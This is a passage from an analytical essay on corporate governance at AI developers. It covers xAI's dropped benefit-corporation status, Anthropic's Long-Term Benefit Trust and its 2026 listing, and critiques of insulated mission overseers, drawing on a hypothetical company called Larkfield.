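Musk's own AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit corporation status, and hardly anyone noticed. It had registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's business portal. As a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the PBC, its purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada requires more of these companies than Delaware does. The Decoder reported that xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

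xAI reportedly gave up this status in May 2024, the year in which Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada state records. Fan and Nguyen, whose article appeared that spring, still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups with innovative governance.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026) reported that public records listed SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, a title that normally belongs to the owner who runs a limited liability company. SpaceX went public in June, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

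Nevada's law differs from Delaware's, and a private company can act more quietly than a listed one, which would have to ask its stockholders for their votes in public. Still, xAI's reporting duty under Nevada law was stricter than Delaware's, and it did not stop the company from giving up its benefit corporation status. People outside the company had not heard about the change, so they could not object to it.

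### Why permission might be enough

Some supporters would accept most of this criticism but say that critics expect the wrong thing from the PBC. Rick Alexander, who ran the advocacy group The Shareholder Commons, urged Musk in May 2022 to make Twitter a PBC. "If you want a company to be more responsible, a PBC is an enabler," he told Reuters (Kerber 2022). An enabler helps people who already want to act well, and Alexander did not claim that a PBC would change the minds of those who don't.

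Permission to weigh the public's interests against profit can matter a good deal in a boardroom. Larkfield's directors cannot argue that a delay pays for itself in the long run if the model might cause harm that nobody ever traces to the company, because Larkfield would then lose $150 million by waiting and get nothing back. A PBC's board, unlike an ordinary one, can honestly record in its minutes that it waited to prevent such harm, and a chief executive who wants to release the model cannot end the discussion by claiming that the law forbids the directors to lose money for strangers.

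Alexander also claimed that the form would help Twitter serve the public even if Musk later sold the company or lost control of it. This is harder to accept. A buyer with a majority of the votes could replace the directors and then drop the form. If the buyer kept the form, the new directors could strike a different balance with the same legal protection.

So the permission is most useful to directors whom investors cannot easily remove, but the PBC statute does not protect directors from removal. At OpenAI, that protection comes from the nonprofit's power to choose directors, and at Anthropic it comes from the trust's.

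## The case for a trust that elects directors

Anthropic was a PBC before it had a trust, and its leaders thought the PBC form too weak on its own, because directors still answered only to stockholders. Anthropic added in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares, which ties them more closely to investors. To address this, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as "a different kind of stockholder" and which votes for directors but has almost no money at stake.

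The argument for a trust that elects directors begins with externalities, which Anthropic expected to be unusually large in AI. Customers, staff and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it causes them, but the general public has no contract with it and so no bargaining power. Anthropic therefore thought the ordinary rules of corporate governance would serve the public badly.

Anthropic designed the Trust for rare, extreme decisions. It thought safety and commercial success usually support each other, so it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. Their role was to make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure those models against hostile states, even if that meant a competitor reached the market first.

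*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman, adds a commercial reason. Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, which meant investors had to be able to make money. A trust suits that aim because it takes votes away from investors without reducing their share of the profits.

This argument is better than the one for the PBC alone because it deals with who can remove the directors. But a trust depends heavily on its trustees. With no money at stake, they have no financial reason to rush a release, but they also lose nothing if they are badly informed or too friendly with management. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to others.

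### How the 2023 design works

Anthropic amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock has very little financial value, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

The trust is legally a purpose trust, with the same purpose as Anthropic. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised in its 2021 certificate to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current wording is "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither version specifies how a trustee should weigh making a model safer against releasing it earlier.

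The five trustees vote as a unit. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviews:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
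- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because the trustees must re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also mean that a trustee who falls out with the other four can soon lose the seat.

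The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. Anthropic must warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The trustees cannot veto these steps, but they can ask their directors to vote against them, which works only if those directors have enough votes.

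Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company enforce the trustees' duties, and gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The trustees may have to restrain either of them. A member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting these duties could not sue them.

On a board of five, the trustees would elect one director, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. In any case, they would elect a majority within four years, by 2027. Anthropic planned to phase in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

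### The record of appointments

Anthropic had planned something like the Trust from the start. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. That appointment seems to have come a year late, when Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined the board in 2024. In *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, Pasricha describes a period when the Trust controlled one of the board's five seats.

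In May 2025 the Trust chose Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix, as a director. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025), he joined Kreps on the board, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Neither Hastings nor Kreps had made his career in AI safety, so they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous, though that needn't disqualify them.

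The board later grew to seven. The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, also joined. Anthropic's announcement did not say that the Trust had appointed him, but loops infers that it did from the way the other seats were filled. Counting him, Narasimhan, Kreps and Hastings, the Trust then had four of the seven directors, a majority it reached before the 2027 deadline.

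The Trust's four directors served together for less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and loops suggests that this was probably because of a conflict of interest. That left three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest himself. The seat was still empty on 7 October, more than four months later. In the meantime, Anthropic had amended its charter and submitted a draft registration statement, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

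The delay counts against the Trust, though not necessarily against its design. The trustees apparently had the power to restore their majority during the months when Anthropic was preparing to reorganise, but they did not use it. They may have had a good reason, such as a slow search for the right person. The Voting Agreement, an unpublished contract, may also have limited whom they could choose.

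The trustees have changed as well. Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Shah praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has also joined. Both know a great deal about governments and institutions, but neither specialises in testing AI models.

### The kill switch

Nobody knew in 2023 how trustees of this kind would behave, so Anthropic gave its stockholders a way to overrule them. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust or its powers. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this last power a failsafe,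 but stockholders could also use it to disable the Trust.

If stockholders can abolish the Trust, the trustees might keep their power only as long as they avoid using it against the stockholders. Suppose Larkfield's trustees replaced a director to secure the three-month delay. Investors who wanted the $150 million could not remove the new director, but with enough votes they could take away the trustees' right to appoint directors. Knowing this, the trustees might decide not to act.

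Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about safety at AI companies, raised this problem in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had said the required supermajorities would grow with the Trust's power, but its announcement did not give their size. Stein-Perlman argued nobody could judge the failsafe without those numbers. He was also puzzled that the company and its stockholders could enforce the trust agreement.

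He then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that the only new information of even moderate importance was the voting thresholds for changing the Trust. He saw the absence of anything worse as slightly favourable to Anthropic, but said all his concerns still stood in some form.

Anthropic had already published its defence of the switch. It wanted to make the Trust hard to undo, but thought it "rare to get something like this right on the first try". It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and it set the required supermajorities to rise over time because it expected experience to reduce the need for changes while the stakes grew. These are reasonable grounds for having a switch, but not for requiring outsiders to request a certificate from Delaware to learn its terms.

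Investors had the opposite worry. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic had raised $7 billion over the previous year, mostly from Amazon and Google. A power to overrule the trustees, which made Stein-Perlman doubt the Trust, would have reassured investors like these.

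### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It now has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the powers of each class.

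| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust, which holds one share | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it | Yes |
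| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. Anthropic's seven co-founders each have one vote on how Founder LLC votes, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of the vote on these matters. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, as Popular AI explains. Selling more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' percentage.

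The founders needed this special share because they own much less than half of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that they had divided their ownership almost equally, which left each with a modest stake. The prospectus attributed about 1.7 billion Class A shares to the seven founders, including some stock options and shares that Dario Amodei votes on others' behalf. Based on the company's value after its first day of trading, that is roughly an eighth of the stock.

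In a filing quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. Dividing control among them is also safer than giving it all to one person, as SpaceX did with Elon Musk. Anthropic warned investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

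But this reason for trusting the founders differs from the 2023 case for the Trust, which relied on people with no money at stake. At the offering price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion in Anthropic stock. Their long record together is some evidence that they are sincere about safety, but they also have a financial interest in the company.

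#### Whether the kill switch survived

loops examined the certificate as amended in September 2026 and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The certificate does allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the Trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. loops presumes that the override provision is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

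The registration statement also provides for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic therefore expects that the Trust's special power could end, but its published explanation does not show that stockholders can still end it against the trustees' wishes.

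If they can, and if Founder LLC's vote counts towards the supermajority, then the listing changed who controls the switch. Outside investors could not use it without the founders, because the Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the vote. If the threshold were 75%, for illustration, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1%. If it were 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders already own some Class A shares. The trustees would be safer from investors acting alone but would depend more on the founders' goodwill.

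#### Three Trust seats or four

Before the listing, the Trust elected four of the seven directors. Anthropic still told investors that the directors elected through Class T make up a majority of the board. According to an Associated Press account carried by Boston 25 News, however, the Trust elects three directors, the other stockholders elect three, and the Trust nominates a seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that seventh director.

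These accounts are consistent if Class T has four seats and one of them carries an extra condition. The filing supports that reading, since it states only that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors. On that reading, the Trust nominally has four seats but can fill or empty only three by itself. The account by loops of the September certificate doesn't mention the condition on the fourth seat, so Anthropic probably added it for the listing.

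The Trust's voting power indirectly helped the founders obtain this control. Because the Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't have to keep its nominating committee fully independent. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, which can block the Trust's fourth director.

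### If the trustees lost confidence in the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, and they have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would have to act through the board. They could start by asking their three directors to support a change of chief executive. They could replace any who refused without anyone else's consent, which would give them three certain votes.

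If the seventh seat were empty and the other three directors supported Amodei, the three Trust directors would not have enough votes. Under Delaware's default rule, a board acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, and three out of six is not a majority. Amodei could not properly break a tie over his own job, but the motion would fail even if he attended and abstained, because the Trust directors would still be one vote short. They could win three votes to two if he stayed away, but he would have little reason to do so.

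If the seventh seat were filled, its director would have the deciding vote. The trustees could try to persuade the director, but they could not appoint a replacement unless the nominating committee agreed. Boston 25 News quotes Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis making the same point about the Trust: if the trustees disagree with the directors, "they may not be able to remove a majority".

The trustees would have another option if some of the founders shared their doubts. Four founders could use Founder LLC's vote to replace one of the three other directors, and the new director could then vote with the Trust's three to dismiss Amodei. His co-founders would therefore be the greatest threat to his position. Because they work with him, they might also be the first people outside the Trust to notice a serious problem, but each could lose billions of dollars if his dismissal lowered the share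 price.

Even without allies, the trustees' directors could demand evidence, press for an independent investigation and put their objections in the minutes. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing, and Hastings was the board's lead independent director, so the directors the Trust chose have some influence beyond their votes. The trustees could also refuse to nominate a seventh director, leaving three votes on each side. Their directors could then block ordinary board decisions, unless the chief executive still had his power to break ties.

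The same vote count applies to delaying a model release. Larkfield's trustees had four directors of their own, so they could secure the delay even if every investor opposed it. Under Anthropic's arrangement, they would need one more vote. Israel was probably right that the trustees could not suddenly remove the chief executive as OpenAI's board had done, but this limit also makes the Trust less useful in an emergency.

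### Who gained power in 2026

The founders gained the most. The changes to the board show how the balance moved over 18 months.

| Group | May 2025, five seats | Early October 2026, seven seats | After the listing, seven seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2 | 4, including one empty | 3, and the right to nominate a fourth |
| Founders | 2 | 2 | 3, through Founder LLC's vote |
| Outside investors | 1 | 1 | No seat of their own |

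The trustees are stronger than they were in 2025, because they have a slightly larger share of the votes (three of seven, up from two of five) and can nominate a fourth director. But they are weaker than they were just before the listing, when they could apparently fill four seats without anyone else's approval. In 2023 Anthropic promised the Trust the power to elect a majority of the board, and letting someone else veto the fourth director falls short of that in substance.

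Investors lost more of their formal power. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for Series C and later investors, so that their views would be represented "into the future". After the listing, the Trust and Founder LLC between them can elect every director. Public stockholders can still sell their shares, and those with large enough holdings can sue. Large investors can also refuse to fund the company's next purchase of computers, which may influence the board more than a vote would.

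Investors at Larkfield could replace a cautious PBC board, but investors at Anthropic can no longer do so by themselves, which is a gain for safety. However, the trustees now depend on cooperation from founders whose wealth is tied to the company. The arrangement could work well if the founders remain as careful as they say they are. If they change their minds about safety, the trustees can resist them on the board but will probably need another vote to stop them.

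The Standard reports that after most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. A buyer of most of the Class A shares could not then replace all the directors at one annual meeting. But unless a charter provides otherwise, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Without an exception to that rule, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had put sales ahead of safety.

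## The case that these structures do too little or too much

Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit are mission overseers, people given power over a company to protect its mission. The company's investors did not choose them and cannot easily vote them out. But a company needs cash, computers and skilled staff, and the people who supply these can threaten to stop. Several critics expect overseers to give in to such threats. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that this could happen, but they also warn that overseers who answer to nobody may go too far and harm both the mission and the investors.

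### How a mission drifts

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, writing about listed companies, call a company's gradual loss of its social commitments "amoral drift". A bidder might offer a high price for a company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A stockholder with a few shares may dislike pollution, but her shares won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Directors who foresee this may have the company pollute first, to raise profits before a bidder can promise to.

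*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies were private at the time, without many small stockholders for a bidder to tempt, and had already limited their investors' power. The chapter attributes the danger to "superstakeholders", its name for staff and suppliers who also hold large stakes in a company's future profits. People on a plain salary usually want a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed and would earn little if it succeeded, but people whose shares might be worth millions have a reason to want the gamble. Superstakeholders can also hurt the company by leaving, which ordinary stockholders cannot do.

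The corporate governance scholar Roberto Tallarita had reached a similar conclusion in December 2023. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his argument that a company serious about a social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, and that even creative structures would struggle to contain the profit motive. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024), Tallarita added that investors were unlikely to provide the huge sums AI needs without demanding and getting control rights.

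Anthropic's listing counts against that last claim, since investors bought shares that together carry less than half of the general vote. However, the people they allowed to keep control were mainly founders, who also gain when the share price rises. Investors might have been less willing to give the same power to people with no financial stake.

#### The next funding round

Even without a vote, investors can steer a company by paying in instalments. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes how venture capital firms spread their money over several rounds, so that their leverage grows as the company's cash runs out. The company can look for money elsewhere, but new investors will wonder why those who know it best have stopped paying.

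Weiss uses a calculation to show that even a perfect overseer would sometimes give in to an investor. Suppose a product would be worth 5 to society as it stands, and 15 with an extra safety feature. The company depends on an investor who will let it close, an outcome worth 0, unless it releases the product immediately. An overseer who cares only about society releases the product without the feature, because 5 is more than 0. Giving in therefore doesn't prove that an overseer is corrupt or insincere. Only a "fundamentalist" who refused every avoidable risk could ignore the threat, and Weiss thinks such a person would harm society by blocking useful products.

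The table shows the result for society in Weiss's three cases. The last column is not part of his example, and is based on the assumption that a board interested only in profit would release every product at once, without the feature.

| Product's value without and with the feature | Overseer free of pressure | Overseer facing the threat | Board interested only in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 and −5 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
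| −5 and 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 and 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The threat leaves society worse off by 5 in one case and by 10 in another. But even under pressure, the overseer stops both harmful releases that the profit-seeking board would make. Weiss's numbers therefore support only the limited criticism that overseers may fail to improve acceptable products, though they can block the worst ones.

This assumes that overseers can tell a harmful product from a useful one. Weiss doubts they can, because outsiders know less about the technology than the people building it. Even an overseer with no conflict of interest could misread the test results and release the product worth −15.

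The investor also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Closing the company would destroy the investor's own stake, so a stubborn overseer might doubt the threat and refuse to give in. Weiss thinks this kind of leverage is strongest when a company is young. Anthropic can now sell shares on Nasdaq, which makes it harder for any one investor to cut off its funding.

In OpenAI's restructuring, a funder got part of what it wanted. According to Fried and Reiter, the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with a corporation that had no cap. OpenAI removed the cap but kept the nonprofit in control.

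#### Computing contracts

Developers of large models often get their computing power from companies that partly own them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that cloud computing credits are believed to have made up much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. It also cites an interview in which Sam Altman said OpenAI's work would be more or less paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

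A profit cap would do little to restrain an investor of this kind. As Weiss points out, large technology companies often invest to get early access to a start-up's technology or to sell it cloud services, and a cap on dividends doesn't limit either benefit. Taking away the investor's vote may not help much either. The Class N stock that Anthropic's business partners hold carries no general vote, but a partner that supplies computers could still ask for a higher price or a faster product launch when the contract is up for renewal.

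A company can reduce this pressure by using several suppliers. Anthropic has taken money from both Amazon and Google, which run competing cloud businesses, so it has an alternative if one of them becomes difficult. A long contract also helps, since a supplier that has promised capacity for years cannot lawfully withdraw it just because it dislikes a three-month delay.

#### Staff who own shares

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors were backing away from buying employees' shares, and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. In February 2024, the company completed a deal that let employees sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the lower valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the higher one.

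*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* interprets the staff's threat as superstakeholders protecting their money, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The staff may also have liked Altman or thought the board incompetent. Whatever their motives, they risked little by making the threat, because skilled AI developers could easily find other jobs.

The chapter considers granting staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over pay, and the chapter favours giving that job to an outside body like Anthropic's Trust rather than to a board that might itself drift. Some harms might also appear long after the three years ended.

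Alternatively, a company could borrow money and pay its staff in cash. It might issue bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. The existing owners would lose money if the mission failed, so they would have a reason to defend it. But few people with enough money to finance an AI company would lend on these terms.

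#### An irreplaceable founder

Some founders attract money, staff and customers that would not come without them. Weiss writes that if such a founder leaves early, investors may feel they own an empty shell. A founder who threatens to resign over a safety rule can therefore frighten a board as much as an investor who threatens to stop funding the company.

Having seven co-founders makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them, unless they leave together.

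Weiss suggests judging any structure by asking whose departure would hurt the company most. Because the charter so often doesn't identify these people, he thinks structures like these may be better at advertising a commitment to safety than at enforcing it. He still accepts that formal control matters, since the founder would hardly need to threaten to leave if the overseers had no power to impose the safety rule.

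### Overseers who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter found three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with overseers whose mission sharply conflicted with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the controlling trust or foundation needs the company's profits to fund its work.

They call the overseers "agents without principals". An agent acts for someone else, the principal, who can usually reward or replace the agent. Stockholders can pay a chief executive in shares, for example, because the share price roughly measures what they want, but no price measures whether AI "benefits all of humanity".

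Any simple substitute for the profit incentive would distort the overseers' decisions. If Larkfield paid its trustees for every month without an accident, they would have a reason never to release anything. Paying them for every patient its models helped to diagnose would give them a reason to ignore the testers' warning about pathogens. A designer can at most remove the incentives to pursue profit, which leaves the overseers with only their own view of the mission to guide them.

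Overseers in that position might do too little, because resisting investors is unpleasant and earns them nothing. They might also pursue a mistaken idea of the mission and do great damage, because nobody can stop them. Fried and Reiter think this second failure happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales in Israel, but the sales became permanent. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety, but he returned, and leading safety-minded researchers later left. Investors also suffered or came close to disaster in both cases, so Fried and Reiter call the pattern "double trouble".

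At both companies the overseers were fully insulated, meaning that investors had no legal way to end the arrangement. Anthropic's trustees were only partly insulated because of the kill switch. Investors may have had another safeguard before the listing. Anthropic's charter allowed an unpublished agreement to require the consent of either the investors' own director or 61% of the board for certain decisions. The Trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have reached that threshold alone.

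Fried and Reiter prefer partial insulation. They expect fear of the switch to discourage trustees from acting unreasonably, and they doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger.

They also expect OpenAI's current overseers to be cautious about confronting investors for now. OpenAI has replaced most of the directors who dismissed Altman, and its rivals have caught up, so holding back its models would achieve less. The nonprofit also owns 26% of the company, so higher profits would give its directors more money to spend on causes they favour. Over decades, however, people with different concerns will replace them, so a structure that may do too little now could do too much later.

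#### What a kill switch costs

Suppose Larkfield's trustees can order a delay that costs the company $50 million a month, but holders of 75% of the shares can remove the trustees. The shareholders differ in how much of this cost they will tolerate.

| Stockholders | Share of the votes | Vote to remove the trustees if a delay costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient investors | 40% | $100 million |
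| Moderate investors | 20% | $200 million |
| Patient investors | 20% | $400 million |
| Founders and staff | 20% | No limit |

The trustees can safely order the three-month delay that the testers first wanted. It costs $150 million, and only the impatient investors would vote against them. They can delay for up to eight months, at a cost of $400 million. Beyond that, holders of 80% of the votes would oppose them and they would lose their positions. If the threshold for removing them were 60%, they could delay for only four months. If it were 85%, the investors could never remove them without help from founders or staff, so the trustees would be almost fully insulated.

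Now suppose the testers ask for a full year, at a cost of $600 million. Under the 75% rule, the trustees cannot give it to them. Because the rule depends only on votes, it protects investors if the testers' alarm is unfounded but exposes the public if it is justified.

Fried and Reiter would answer that the investors can distinguish between them. If good evidence of danger doubled the cost each group would accept, the trustees could spend $800 million and the year's delay would be safe. Investors might accept the higher cost, especially if they feared public anger or government intervention. But they would have to believe the trustees' evidence, and most of the harm from a pathogen would fall on other people. The trustees would also have to guess how long the investors would wait, and cautious trustees might stop at five months when they could have had eight.

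Tallarita agrees that insulation is not enough but proposes a different remedy. He argues that no contract can specify in advance which chief executive to hire or when to dismiss one, and that outsiders can hardly judge a future director's character. He wants AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, and to give outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. These outsiders would hold overseers accountable for neglecting the public, rather than for the losses they cause investors, as a kill switch does. This is the better aim, but he has no working design and concedes that the problem may have no solution.

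### How much three companies can show

Two failures among three companies is a bad record, but a very small sample. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic at all, because two firms are too few to separate the effects of structure from those of everything else about them. Fried and Reiter do not claim that fully insulated overseers always fail, and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's are good for society. They also list several possible reasons why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, including its youth and the particular people in charge. Their confidence in the kill switch therefore depends more on their theory than on Anthropic's short record.

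Public crises are also the easiest events to count. For about 20 years, Ben & Jerry's and its owner, Unilever, settled their disputes in private, and the overseers say that they saved a factory in Vermont from closure in 2008. At an AI company, a similar success might be a month's delay in releasing a dangerous model, and few people outside the company would hear of it. Cases in which overseers privately gave in are just as hard to see, so the missing evidence could weaken either criticism.

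The claim that overseers achieved the opposite of their mission is also hard to test, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if they had done nothing. The researchers who left OpenAI after Altman's return might have left anyway if they were already unhappy with its direction. Fried and Reiter claim only that the attempt to remove Altman "may well" have made OpenAI less safe, which is about as much as the evidence supports. They add that the directors' real motives may have had little to do with safety.

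Fried discloses that he has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to compare the paper's account of that dispute with others, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### One careful company among many

Even perfect overseers control only their own company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that the public gains nothing from caution at OpenAI or Anthropic if equally capable rivals rush ahead. Ordinary companies can promise investors higher returns and may tempt away engineers who want to work on the most advanced systems. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without overseers to take up any profitable projects that a restrained company abandons.

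How much this matters depends on how far behind the rivals are. If another developer could release an equally dangerous model next week, Larkfield's three-month delay would cost it $150 million and protect almost nobody. If the nearest rival were a year behind, the same delay would give the public three more months to prepare, and Larkfield would still be first. Restraint is therefore most valuable at a company with a clear lead. A company that is behind can still make its own products safer for their users, but it can do little about a danger that every developer is creating.

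### Whether the law must do the work

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. In May 2024 they published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* in *The Economist*, which Fried and Reiter cite for its account of safety-minded staff leaving after Altman's return. Toner and McCauley's view deserves some weight because they had held the legal power that defenders of nonprofit control rely on and had tried to use it, though one defeat cannot show that every structure would fail.

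Board Agenda quotes Tallarita as saying that governance innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". If AI became uncontrollable, he thought, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. A law also has advantages over any charter, because it can bind all the competitors in a country at once and a company's investors cannot remove the regulator.

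The best reply is that law and corporate structure depend on each other. Regulators rely on companies to tell them what a model can do, so even a good law may be applied too late if directors hide a bad test result. Someone also has to make these decisions until laws are passed, and Tallarita himself accepts that good corporate governance can help in the meantime.

OpenAI's restructuring supports this reply. Two attorneys general could insist on nonprofit control because OpenAI had begun as a charity, and they would have had no comparable power over an ordinary start-up.

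Some proposals would combine the two deliberately. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could give well-governed companies public contracts or more freedom in how they test their models. At the extreme, a government could allow only companies with an approved structure to develop AI. It could also appoint one or two directors, who would learn what was happening inside the company without controlling it.

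These proposals counter the claim that structure is pointless, but accepting them means conceding that companies cannot be left to choose their own restraints. McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledge that the proposals also carry a risk, because an impressive structure may give regulators a false sense of security. If a government relaxed its testing rules for a company because it had a trust, and the trustees then gave in to a supplier of computers, the public would lose the protection of both the rules and the trust.

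## The case that judgement and decision procedures matter more than structure

Under each of these structures, someone at Larkfield still has to read the testers' report and decide what to do about it. Some critics think the outcome depends less on who appointed the directors than on what kind of people they are and how they decide.

This view combines two claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. The first is that no structure can supply good judgement, so poorly chosen directors will decide badly under any charter. The second is that even good directors with all the legal power they need will fail without an agreed procedure for making decisions.

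### What a charter cannot settle in advance

Founders write a charter years before they know which decisions it must cover. Suppose Larkfield's charter forbids the sale of any model that gives usable advice on making a pathogen. Testers try 200 times to get such advice and succeed six times. The directors must decide whether a 3% success rate breaks the rule, and whether one success in 10,000 would. They must also decide what to do about advice that a vaccine researcher needs but a terrorist could use.

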